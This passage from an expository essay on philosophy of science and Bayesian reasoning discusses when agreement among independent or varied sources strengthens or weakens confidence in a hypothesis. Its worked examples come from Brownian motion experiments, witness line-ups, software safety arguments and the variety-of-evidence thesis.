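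Tracing reports back to the original evidence is difficult in practice. People rarely know who has spoken to whom, and two-way conversations create loops, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not allow. Even if everyone's connections were known, the tracing could take too much computation. Simulations of social networks therefore often treat each person's contacts as independent, which can count the same evidence twice and produce beliefs that are too extreme.

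Pilditch and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. Societies could limit how densely online networks connect people. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, may also help, because someone with good evidence that the crowd is wrong has reason to bet heavily against it. A simpler remedy is to pass on details about the original source. If three people each say that someone saw a bear, a listener may count three sightings, but if they all say that John saw it on Tuesday at 10 p.m., the listener can tell there was only one.

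## Whether using different methods makes evidence independent

Using methods that have little in common is one way to avoid a shared fault, and scientists and philosophers often call the resulting evidence independent. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can trust what several kinds of microscope show because they rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Wesley Salmon made a similar argument about the physicist Jean Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Perrin measured it in many different ways, and Salmon thought the agreement between his results would be a miracle if matter were not made of molecules and atoms.

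Stegenga and Menon call sources *ontically independent* when they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. This depends only on the methods, so a light microscope and an electron microscope are ontically independent whatever researchers use them to study. Conditional independence is relative to a hypothesis, so the same two instruments can have it for one hypothesis but not another. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence is not enough to make agreement between sources count as support for a hypothesis, though many philosophers have assumed that it is.

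### Unconnected methods with dependent reports

In one of their examples, a doctor wants to know whether a patient will live. A nurse reports that the patient is receiving drug X, and a life-support machine shows that the patient is receiving drug Y. Each drug helps such patients, but together they form a lethal toxin. Suppose that one patient in ten receives each drug, independently of the other, and that 50% survive with neither drug, 90% with one and 5% with both. If both reports are accurate, the probability of survival is about 57% before any report, 82% after either one alone and 5% after both. In their murder mystery example, a hair and a bloodstain also support a hypothesis separately but count against it together.

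Stegenga and Menon reject the objection that the two reports are not independent because the drugs interact. They argue that it changes the meaning of ontic independence. If we have to know how the drugs affect survival before we can call the reports independent, we are judging independence relative to a particular hypothesis, as conditional independence does, rather than comparing methods.

They admit their examples are contrived. The drug reports are also unusual because they describe causes of the patient's survival, whereas most sources detect effects of whatever the hypothesis describes. But milder failures are common. Suppose one doctor sees a rash and another measures a fever. The methods have nothing in common, and both findings support a diagnosis of measles. But another infection could cause both symptoms, so the second finding adds less than it would if the two were conditionally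 independent.

Evidence from a single method can also be independent. Repeated readings from one instrument are conditionally independent if its error rates are known and its errors are purely random.

Ontic independence is fairly easy to check, and it protects against errors from a shared step, such as the sample preparation that misled researchers about the mesosome. Stegenga and Menon point out that conditional independence is much harder to verify. For example, nobody can measure how often two experiments would agree if matter were not made of molecules, because nobody can run them in a world without molecules.

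### Schupbach's objection

Schupbach argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to describe varied evidence. In his view, an account of varied evidence should fit the cases in which scientists rightly treat their evidence as varied. He counts the experiments on Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, as such a case, and argues that none of the usual kinds of probabilistic independence fits them.

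The experiments began in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of *Clarkia pulchella* pollen moving in water. Brown first suspected a cause peculiar to these grains, which are unusually large and cylindrical. But pollen from other plants also moved, as did powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later experimenters changed the fluid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. Perrin concluded that the motion must come from movements within the fluid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

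Schupbach first considers unconditional independence, which would require that seeing Brownian motion in one experiment not change the probability of seeing it in another. Suppose that one experimenter suspends dust in water and another suspends it in ethanol. Nearly everything else is the same, so seeing motion in the water raises the probability of seeing it in the ethanol. Unconditional independence was always an unpromising requirement, since any two accurate sources tend to agree.

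The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a subtler condition, that the methods' chances of *failure* should be independent. If each of n methods misleads us with probability p, all of them mislead us at once with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.2, a single method misleads one time in five, but five methods all do so only about three times in 10,000. Wimsatt concluded that adding methods always increases reliability. (The result is not the probability that the hypothesis is false once five reports have agreed, which also depends on its prior probability and on how often the methods detect a true hypothesis. In the five-study example that probability is about 0.004, twelve times as high.)

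Schupbach accepts the calculation but denies that its assumption fits the experiments. The trials with pollen and with mineral powder could both be misleading because of the water, the surroundings or the way the particles were suspended, so if we learned that one was misleading, we would trust the other less.

The third candidate is Fitelson's confirmational independence, which the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has applied to climate models. It requires the *Clarkia* result to support Perrin's hypothesis equally strongly whether or not we have already seen other pollens move. Schupbach finds it implausible that the result meets this requirement. If the hypothesis is false, something in pollen generally may cause the motion, so each pollen that moves makes us expect the next one to move.

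Partial independence does not solve the problem either. Some of these experiments are far from independent, and Schupbach sees no reason to think that less dependent ones would have served their purpose better. The *Clarkia* explanation was a good reason to try another pollen, and an experiment that differed in every respect would not have tested that explanation more directly.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

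As an alternative, Schupbach proposes in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that a new method adds support when it could rule out an explanation that the earlier results had not. His account builds on an earlier proposal by Paul Horwich. For example, several methods may have produced the same result, which both the favoured hypothesis and a rival can explain. Researchers then find a new method for which the hypothesis strongly predicts the same result and the rival strongly predicts its absence. If the result appears again, the hypothesis gains support.

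To make this precise, Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a result e:

explanatory power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

The scale runs from −1 to 1. When the hypothesis comes close to 1 for the new result, and the rival comes close to 1 for its absence, the result is almost certain if the hypothesis is true and almost impossible if the rival is true. By Bayes' rule, the hypothesis's probability is then multiplied by about 1/P(new result). Since the result almost never appears when the rival is true, P(new result) can be at most about 1 − P(rival). Therefore, with all probabilities taken after the earlier results,

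new probability of the hypothesis ≥ old probability / (1 − probability of the rival), approximately.

The more plausible the rival was, the more the hypothesis gains when it is eliminated.

In his first two experiments, Brown put pollen in water and looked at it through a microscope, changing only the plant. Suppose that after seeing the *Clarkia* grains move, someone gives the four possible explanations the probabilities in the first row below. The numbers are invented, and under each explanation, the motion in a given experiment is either certain or impossible.

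| Motion seen so far in | Molecules in the fluid | Shape of *Clarkia* grains | A vital force in living matter | Something else in the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarkia* pollen | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Other pollens as well | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Still more pollens | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Mineral powder as well | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Changing the plant raises the probability of the molecular explanation from 0.20 to 0.33, because it eliminates the explanation based on the grains' shape. Further pollens add nothing, because every remaining explanation predicts that they will move. Mineral powder then eliminates the vital force explanation. If the experimenter had looked at *Clarkia* grains through a microscope based on different physics, the first row would not have changed, since all four explanations predict that the grains would still move. The new microscope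 would have helped only if the motion might have been an optical illusion.

Some rival explanations can both be true, as the motion could in principle come from both molecules and a vital force. Schupbach treats such cases separately, because eliminating the vital force also eliminates one way for the molecular hypothesis to be true. This seems unnecessary, because if mineral powder would almost certainly move given molecular motion and almost certainly stay still given a vital force, the probability that both explanations are true must already be close to zero. The inequality above holds whether or not the rivals exclude each other.

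In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen objects that the near-certainty is plausible only when the new method is so similar to the old ones that researchers already expect the change to make no difference. This is a fair criticism of the formal conditions, but the basic idea doesn't need them. If the new result had a probability of 0.8 under the hypothesis and 0.4 under every alternative, it would still double the hypothesis's odds.

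### How far the accounts disagree

Stegenga and Menon reply that Schupbach is wrong to reject the probabilistic account. They agree that conditional independence given that the hypothesis is false does not guarantee added support by itself, but correctly point out that their proof never relied on that condition alone. This does not answer the objection that the Brownian experiments do not meet all the proof's conditions. The two sides are answering different questions. Stegenga and Menon give a condition that guarantees some added support, while Schupbach describes how a particular kind of research gains support without meeting that condition. Both agree that conditional independence does not justify the special force that people often attribute to varied evidence.

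Schupbach's conditions are not necessary for added support either. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the criticism of independence but gives a counterexample to Schupbach's alternative. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder. Suppose there are four people in the room and five equally likely suspects, and the witness tells the truth while the others guess at random. If all four people name the same suspect, one after another, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 100%. The agreement supports the suspect's guilt, but it can't be explained by all four having seen the crime, and Harris finds no other explanation that fits Schupbach's scheme.

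Ordinary likelihood ratios can handle both the room and the pollen examples. *The Unity of Robustness* takes this general approach, using the identity that multiplies the separate likelihood ratios by A(H)/A(not-H). Dethier considers it simpler than Schupbach's account, which needs stronger assumptions. But it is less informative, because it does not show which experiment would have a favourable ratio. Asking which rival explanations remain is more useful for choosing one.

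Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, goes further and denies that reaching the same result by different methods has any advantage. Hudson first argues that conditional independence is too easy to achieve. Once we assume that a claim is true, a second run of the same experiment is supposedly independent of the first, so a scientist could make the claim as probable as possible just by repeating one mediocre experiment, which Hudson considers absurd.

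The argument fails because assuming the claim does not make the runs independent. If the instrument may have a hidden defect, one reading is evidence about the next whether the claim is true or false. Dethier's distinction between random and systematic error explains why variety matters. Repetition reduces random error towards zero but leaves the instrument's bias unchanged. After enough readings, another one adds almost nothing, while a reading from a different instrument still adds something. If an instrument has no such bias, it is not absurd to conclude that repeating the experiment provides strong evidence.

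Hudson also points out that people can agree on something false. In the 16th century, one person might have believed that the Sun goes round the Earth because the Church taught it, another because Copernicus's arguments seemed weak, and a third because they had read Ptolemy. This example counts against the view that agreement guarantees truth, but not against the probabilistic accounts, in which agreement only makes a claim more probable.

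A better example is ten witnesses who report the same six-character licence plate. Salmon argued that such agreement would be good evidence even if none of the witnesses were particularly reliable. Hudson replies that the driver might have a trick plate that shows everyone the same false number. With 36 possible characters, there are about 2.2 billion plates, so chance is a very poor explanation for even two matching reports. Even if only one cab in a million had a trick plate, a trick plate would be about 2,000 times more likely than two random guesses matching. More witnesses would make chance even less plausible but wouldn't help rule out a trick plate. Checking the cab's registration could expose the trick, and Schupbach recommends using methods that differ in this way.

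Hudson prefers to use different methods to discover different properties. For example, a sweet taste, a whitish interior and a crunchy texture together suggest that something is an apple. Similarly, Galileo's observations of Venus and Jupiter revealed new facts that did not fit an Earth-centred universe. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't replace the probabilistic account, because each property is evidence for the same hypothesis and we still have to ask how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Avery's six results, for instance, concerned different properties of one substance but shared a purification step.

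### Agreement among models

A more substantive dispute is whether agreement among theoretical models counts in the same way as agreement among experiments. Dethier argues that it does, because the probability identity applies to any two pieces of evidence, whatever their origin. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had objected that models of one phenomenon often contradict each other, so at most one can be correct. Dethier replies that the models' assumptions need not be compatible, because only the relationship between their results matters. Newtonian physics and general relativity contradict each other, but both give very accurate predictions for many of the same phenomena. Others object that models share unrealistic assumptions. Dethier answers that experiments can also share a questionable instrument.

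Harris argues that Schupbach's account, at least, cannot cover models with incompatible assumptions. Suppose two climate models represent clouds differently and both predict more than 2°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Someone who thinks at most one of the models could be right except by luck cannot explain their agreement by saying that both are adequate. Someone who thinks the treatment of clouds makes no difference already expects the same result from both, so there is no rival explanation to eliminate. Harris adds that someone unsure which view to take faces the same problem.

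That last step seems mistaken. Someone who is unsure can assign some probability to the hypothesis that clouds make no difference and both models are adequate, and some to the rival hypothesis that the first model's result came from its treatment of clouds. They can then use the second model to help decide between the two hypotheses.

Lehtinen disagrees with Dethier for another reason. An experiment produces new observations, while a model shows only what follows from its assumptions. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that we therefore learn nothing from agreement among models, since a perfect reasoner would already know everything the assumptions imply. Lehtinen responds that real scientists are not perfect reasoners. When they derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, they can reasonably become more confident that the result depends on the assumptions the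 models share. But this supports a claim about the world only if there is also empirical evidence for those shared assumptions or for other results that depend on them.

Dethier allows that a model's result may only reveal what earlier evidence already implied, but argues that learning this can still change our confidence. The identity describes how to combine such results but does not supply the probabilities, which Dethier concedes can be very hard to estimate. For example, when climate scientists replace one flawed representation of clouds with another and get the same answer, it is virtually impossible to say how much the agreement adds to the evidence.

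## When more agreement lowers confidence

Dependence between sources usually makes further agreement weaker evidence, but it can also make agreement count against a hypothesis, as with the two drug reports in the hospital example. This can happen when two facts that each favour the hypothesis seldom occur together if it is true. It can also happen when sources agree so consistently that a shared fault becomes the more likely explanation.

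### Two clues that mislead separately

Stegenga and Menon describe a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. A blond hair and some type A blood found at the scene must both have come from the murderer. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and, by itself, raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%.

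But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Together the clues have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lower the probability to 33%. The association factors show where the support went. A(H) is 0.2/(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.56, and A(not-H) is 0.4/(0.4 × 0.4), or 2.5, so

joint likelihood ratio = 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.56/2.5 = 0.5

Outside La Jolla, every blond suspect has type A blood, while in La Jolla only one blond suspect in three does. Once the detective has found the blond hair, the type A blood therefore has a likelihood ratio of one third for La Jolla.

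These are the most extreme figures possible given the separate rates. If 60% of a group have each trait, at least 20% must have both, and if 40% have each, at most 40% can have both. Better sources leave less room for a reversal. In the five-study example, two studies are both positive at least 60% of the time if the hypothesis is true and at most 20% of the time if it is false. A second positive report could therefore reduce the likelihood ratio from 4 to as low as 3, but the two reports together would still favor the hypothesis.

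Stegenga and Menon suggest that the pattern could come from a La Jolla gang that chooses its members by hair colour and blood type. The detective can avoid the mistake by counting how many suspects have both traits.

### A pot that tests positive too often

Shared faults are a more common worry. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical Roman-era pot, dug up in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves. Half of these pots are British and half Italian, and both kinds test positive 90% of the time.

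In general, let c be the probability of a shared fault, and assume for now that it is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. A working source gives a positive report with probability t if the hypothesis is true and f if it is false. A faulty source gives one with probability g either way. If the reports are otherwise independent, n positive reports and no negative ones have

joint likelihood ratio = [(1 − c)tⁿ + c gⁿ] / [(1 − c)fⁿ + c gⁿ]

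Without the fault, this would be (t/f)ⁿ, the ordinary product.

The pot has a 1% chance of being contaminated (c = 0.01). An uncontaminated pot tests positive 70% of the time if it is British (t = 0.7) and 30% if it is not (f = 0.3). A contaminated pot tests positive 90% of the time whatever its origin (g = 0.9). The probability of British origin peaks at 95.4% after five positive tests, falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, and approaches the original 50% as positives continue. The probability of contamination rises from 1% to 6.5% after five tests, 20% after ten and 75% after twenty. It rises because a working test should have given some negative results after twenty tests, even on a British pot.

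Now suppose the five studies have a 10% chance of sharing a fault, such as a bug in their analysis software, that makes every report positive. Otherwise they work as before.

| Positive reports | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis | Probability of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
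| 4 | 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

After five agreeing studies, the probability of the hypothesis is about 0.5, whereas it would be 0.996 if the studies were certain to be working. The fourth and fifth reports each lower the probability because the studies share the possible fault. If each study instead had an independent 10% chance of the same fault, each report would have a likelihood ratio of 2.9, and all five together would have a ratio of about 215.

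### When confidence has to fall

A shared fault does not always have this effect. If the fault is unrelated to the hypothesis and t > f > 0, confidence eventually falls only if g > t, meaning that a faulty source gives positive reports more often than a working source does when the hypothesis is true.

To prove this, first suppose that g is greater than t. As n grows, gⁿ shrinks more slowly than tⁿ or fⁿ, so the fault term comes to dominate both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the joint ratio approaches 1. Since the ratio was above 1 after the first report, it must eventually fall.

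Now suppose that g is no greater than t. After some number of positive reports, let w be the probability that the sources are working if the hypothesis is true, and v the same probability if it is false. Positive reports are better evidence of working sources when the hypothesis is true, so w is at least as large as v. The likelihood ratio of the next positive report is

[g + w(t − g)] / [g + v(f − g)]

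Because w ≥ v and t ≥ g, w(t − g) is at least v(t − g), which is greater than v(f − g) because t > f. The numerator of the fraction is therefore larger than the denominator, so every further positive report raises confidence.

Unanimity is thus suspicious only when we would expect working sources to disagree more than faulty ones. In the example, a working study misses a true hypothesis 20% of the time, while a faulty one always gives a positive report. If faulty studies gave positive reports only 70% of the time, the five positive reports would have a joint ratio of 18, and more positive reports would increase it without limit.

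In the borderline case, where g equals t, confidence rises towards a ceiling. Gunn and colleagues discuss the Rabin-Miller test, which computers use to check whether a number is prime. Primes always pass, and other numbers pass with probability at most 1/4. But a memory error could make the program accept every number, and Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. After 21 passes, such an error is already about as likely as 21 successive misses by a working program, so further passes add little confidence. Cryptographers who want an error rate of 1 in 2¹²⁸ would need 64 passes on a perfect machine, but no number of passes would achieve that rate on a machine with this risk of memory error. Error-correcting memory would lower the error rate far more than extra passes would.

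### Line-ups and independent witnesses

Gunn and colleagues also apply the model to police line-ups, using an experiment in which 48% of witnesses failed to identify the culprit when the culprit was present. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses chose someone, which gives an innocent suspect in a line-up of six about a 13% chance of being picked. They add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

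From a 50% prior, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% with thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses and is lower with ten than with three.

In *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a reply on a statistics blog, the writer finds most of the conclusions reasonable but exaggerated. The writer doubts that many agreeing witnesses could be no better than a random guess, and suspects that this result depends heavily on assuming independence.

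That suspicion is justified in the model, because ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 cases. But people who saw the same crime shared its lighting and distance. Suppose that in half of all cases the witnesses had a good view and identify a guilty suspect 95% of the time, while in the other half they had a poor view and do so only 9% of the time. The average is still 52%. If nothing else changes, three unanimous witnesses now raise the probability of guilt to 98%, and further witnesses who agree never lower it, because witnesses with a good view agree more often than those at a biased line-up. Correlation between working sources can therefore make unanimity less suspicious.

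### Partial faults and dissenting reports

So far, each fault has been either absent or present with a fixed effect on every source. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real biases vary in strength and that the results depend heavily on how they vary. For the five studies, we can replace the 10% chance of a total fault with a 10% chance of a fault that makes each report positive with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The joint likelihood ratio then peaks at 18 after five reports, rather than at 5.2 after three, but still falls to about 3 after twenty.

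The fall is temporary if faulty sources remain slightly informative. Suppose faulty studies give positive reports 98% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The joint ratio peaks at 6.9 after three reports, falls to 5.0 after twelve and then rises without limit, because with enough reports the reader can learn even from faulty studies.

If the fault makes every report positive, one negative report rules it out. Four positive reports and one negative then have a joint ratio of 64, compared with 3.9 for five positive reports. The gap is this large only because the fault never produces a negative report. If faulty studies were positive 95% of the time, the ratios would be about 15 and 4.8.

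Gunn and colleagues find a similar idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. In their model, a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but 95% of both if the proceedings are biased. With half of defendants guilty and 1% of trials biased, the probability of guilt depends on the votes as follows:

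| Votes to convict, out of 23 | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 23 | 59% |
| 22 | 79% |
| 21 | 95% |
| 20 | 99% |

The ancient rule excludes the least reliable convictions, but on these figures a single dissent does not remove the suspicion of bias. Gunn and colleagues warn that the exact figures are probably wrong, partly because judges talk to one another.

### Safety arguments with two legs

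The results change again when the shared fault is related to the hypothesis. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, a long run of positive tests would bring the probability of British origin to 80% instead of 50%. If a fault is more common when the hypothesis is false, positive reports can leave confidence lower than it started.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found this effect in a model of how engineers assess the claim that safety software will fail less than once in a thousand demands. One "leg" of the argument is a long series of tests without a failure. The other is formal verification, a proof that the software meets its specification. Either can mislead, because the specification may be wrong, and the "oracle" that decides whether the system passed each test may also be wrong.

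Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a wrong oracle misses every failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification. A system also tends to be less reliable if its specification is wrong. An expert who doubts the specification may have more reason to doubt the oracle too.

Supporting a claim with two lines of argument, such as testing and verification, often increases confidence in it. In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together reduce it to 4.5%. But when doubts about the specification and the test oracle are very strongly associated, adding a successful verification to successful tests can slightly lower confidence.

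Even a single favourable leg can lower confidence. In another example, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 67% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert had expected a correctly specified system to fail about once in 2,500 demands, which would satisfy the claim but produce about seven failures in the tests. The absence of failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. A wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, which makes an unreliable system more likely.

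The most surprising example combines two legs that are each helpful alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Someone who already has the test results becomes less confident in the software on learning that it has passed verification, because a pass was very unlikely if the specification was correct. Almost no flawed system would pass against a correct specification, and the expert gave the system less than a 1% chance of being flawless. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%. If it is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, and the tests offer no reassurance.

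The order in which evidence is added matters. In their numerical searches, Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence when each raised confidence on its own. In one case, though, the tests raised confidence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Changing the claim can remove part of the problem. If the claim is that the system will *never* fail, successful tests cannot lower confidence in it, because a perfect system passes every test. For the same reason, passing repeated primality tests never lowers confidence that a number is prime.

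Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce these reversals. They found the examples by searching for suitable numbers, and they doubt that some of those numbers are realistic, such as those that imply near-certainty that a specification is correct. Their cautious assumptions probably also exaggerate the effect. Still, the examples show that favourable evidence can lower confidence without any error in the reasoning.

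### Software tests that may be correlated

Later work reaches a similar result without a separate oracle or specification. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow the result of one test to affect the probability that the next one fails. At the extreme, every test has the same result as the first. Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, shows that in that case a system that fails with probability x has a 1 − x chance of passing every test, however many there are, so a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of a perfect record.

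Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence compatible with what an assessor is willing to state in advance. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects at all that the tests are positively correlated, this minimum confidence rises and then falls as successful tests accumulate.

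Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can greatly weaken the conclusions an assessor can draw from them. In one calculation with 100,000 successful tests, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the system fails no more than about once in 21,000 demands. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, that bound weakens to once in 10. These are worst-case figures, and an assessor with more detailed beliefs could often justify more confidence. If the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, successful tests never lower the minimum justified confidence, but suspicion of correlation still keeps it below 100%.

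A few failures can help, as a dissenting judge can, because a mix of successes and failures shows that the tests are not perfectly correlated. A long run of later successes can then bring the minimum confidence close to certainty. In an example about driverless cars, however, each additional failure requires the cars to drive much further to support the same claim. The assessor also needs enough confidence in the system beforehand. If the failures are isolated, and the suspicion of positive correlation is at least as strong as the initial confidence that the cars meet their design target, the minimum confidence stays at zero no matter how far they drive.

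## Whether varied evidence confirms more

A shared fault can undo the value of agreement, so it is natural to look for sources that differ. Philosophers of science have generalized this advice into the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence, other things equal. Landes (2020) recalls in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Paul Horwich called the thesis an "undeniable element" of scientific method and John Earman called it a truism. Since 2002, however, philosophers using probability models have found cases in which it fails.

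### What "other things equal" has to mean

A second reading from an excellent thermometer may be worth more than a first reading from a bad one, but only because the instrument is better. To make the comparison fair, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who started the current debate, require that the hypothesis have the same prior probability for both sets of evidence and that each report be equally strong on its own. The sets then differ only in how their reports are related. Bovens and Hartmann also compare only sets in which every report is positive.

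"Varied" needs a definition too. Earman defined it by how little the pieces of evidence lead us to expect one another, as did Colin Howson and Peter Urbach. On this definition the thesis has a short proof, provided that the hypothesis guarantees every result. Bayes' rule then reduces to

P(H | E₁, E₂) = P(H) / P(E₁, E₂)

Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1 and makes both results certain, and each result has a probability of 0.4. If the first result raises the probability of the second to 0.9, the probability of both is 0.36, and observing both raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.28. If the first result raises the probability of the second only to 0.5, the probability of both is 0.2, and observing both raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.5.

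Hypotheses seldom guarantee results, though, because a prediction also depends on instruments and background assumptions. Without that guarantee, we have to multiply the right-hand side by P(E₁, E₂ | H), and a change that makes two results less likely to occur together may lower this term as well. The proof then works only if we hold fixed how strongly the results are associated when the hypothesis is true. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, sees no justification for counting that association among the "other things" held equal. Horwich instead connected variety with the power to rule out rival hypotheses, an idea Schupbach later developed.

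### An instrument that answers at random

Bovens and Hartmann call evidence varied when its sources do not share reasons for being unreliable. They compare two readings from one instrument with one reading from each of two instruments. Claveau sets out a simplified version of their model, in which an instrument is reliable with probability r and a reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable instrument is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a each time it is used, whether the hypothesis is true or false. The instrument's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true.

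If the hypothesis is false, a positive report can come only from an unreliable instrument, so its probability is (1 − r)a. If the hypothesis is true, a reliable instrument will also give one. Therefore

likelihood ratio of one report = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

Reports from two separate instruments are conditionally independent, so their joint ratio is the square of this one. When both reports come from one instrument, it is either reliable both times or unreliable both times, and an unreliable one gives two positive reports with probability a². Therefore

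likelihood ratio of two reports from one instrument = [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]

Suppose that r and a are both 0.2. One positive report then has a ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. Two positive reports from separate instruments have a ratio of 2.25², or 5.06. Two from the same instrument have a ratio of 0.232/0.032, or 7.25, so the less varied evidence is stronger in this case.

Two positive readings from the same instrument are stronger evidence because repeating the measurement tests the instrument. If the hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, a working instrument and a broken one that reads at random each have a 0.2 probability of giving a positive first reading, so that reading is no evidence about whether the instrument works. After it, a working instrument is certain to give another positive, while a broken one has only a 0.2 probability of doing so. A second positive reading therefore raises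 the probability that the instrument works from 0.2 to 0.556. With separate instruments, the probability that at least one works after two positive readings is only 0.448.

The rest of the calculation is the same in both cases. If a working instrument gave one of the positive readings, the hypothesis is true. If not, the readings are worthless and the hypothesis keeps its prior of 0.2. Its probability is therefore

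- 0.556 + 0.444 × 0.2, or about 0.64, with one instrument
- 0.448 + 0.552 × 0.2, or about 0.56, with two instruments

With a little algebra, the condition for one instrument to beat two becomes

(1 − r)(1 − a) > 0.5

The left-hand side is the probability, before any reading, that the instrument is unreliable and will give a negative report. The condition therefore holds only if the instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable, and an unreliable one usually gives negative reports. About 15% of the possible combinations of r and a meet the condition. The friends who shared a method of reading the sky did not meet it, because their left-hand side was only 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32.

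### A fault that repeats itself

Claveau doubts that unreliable sources in science behave like randomisers. An economist might measure the correlation between the length of unemployment benefits and the unemployment rate across several countries to learn whether long benefits cause unemployment in France. The correlation could mislead because some third factor affects both. If the economist runs the same command on the same data again, the same misleading number will reappear. Yet in Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable calculation could come out positive the first time and negative the second.

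Claveau also discusses the OPERA experiment, whose physicists announced in 2011 that they had measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Many scientists suspected a systematic error. Claveau argues that an identical rerun with the same result would not have changed their minds, because the same error would have explained it. A measurement by another group, ICARUS, was more useful. It used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not in the beam. A detector fault later became the official explanation. Hartmann has since called the randomiser "a strong idealization" that will not hold in many cases.

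Claveau therefore changes one assumption by giving each unreliable source a fixed bias. With probability a, the source always gives positive reports, and otherwise it always gives negative ones. This could describe researchers who keep analysing their data until they get the answer they want, or an animal experiment on a drug that affects humans differently. A single report is as strong as before, and so are two reports from separate sources. But after one positive report, a second from the same source adds nothing, because it is certain to be positive whether the source is reliable or biased.

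The table uses the same figures as before, with r and a both 0.2. Its last two columns give the association factors for two reports from one source.

| An unreliable source | One report | Two from one source | Two from separate sources | A(H) | A(not-H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 2.25 | 7.25 | 5.06 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Has a fixed bias | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.06 | 2.78 | 6.25 |

Sharing an instrument makes true positives coincide more than false ones with a randomiser, but mostly makes false positives coincide with a fixed bias. In the fixed-bias case, the thesis holds for every value of r and a, because the ratio for two separate sources is the square of a ratio greater than 1.

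Real faults are often somewhere between noise and fixed bias. Suppose an unreliable instrument sometimes repeats its first answer and otherwise answers at random. With the same figures, separate instruments become better once the chance of an automatic repeat exceeds about 13%. In this example, at least, Bovens and Hartmann's exception holds only when the fault is almost pure noise.

Neither model covers a miscalibrated instrument, as Claveau acknowledges. If a clock runs slow by a known factor, its readings are wrong but still informative, because its user can correct them.

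### Testing two consequences of one hypothesis

In the models so far, sources report directly on the hypothesis. Scientists more often test one of its consequences, which may fail to occur even if the hypothesis is true, or occur even if it is false. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, restore these consequences to the model and keep the assumption of fixed bias. Evidence can now vary by source, by consequence, by both or by neither, which gives four structures.

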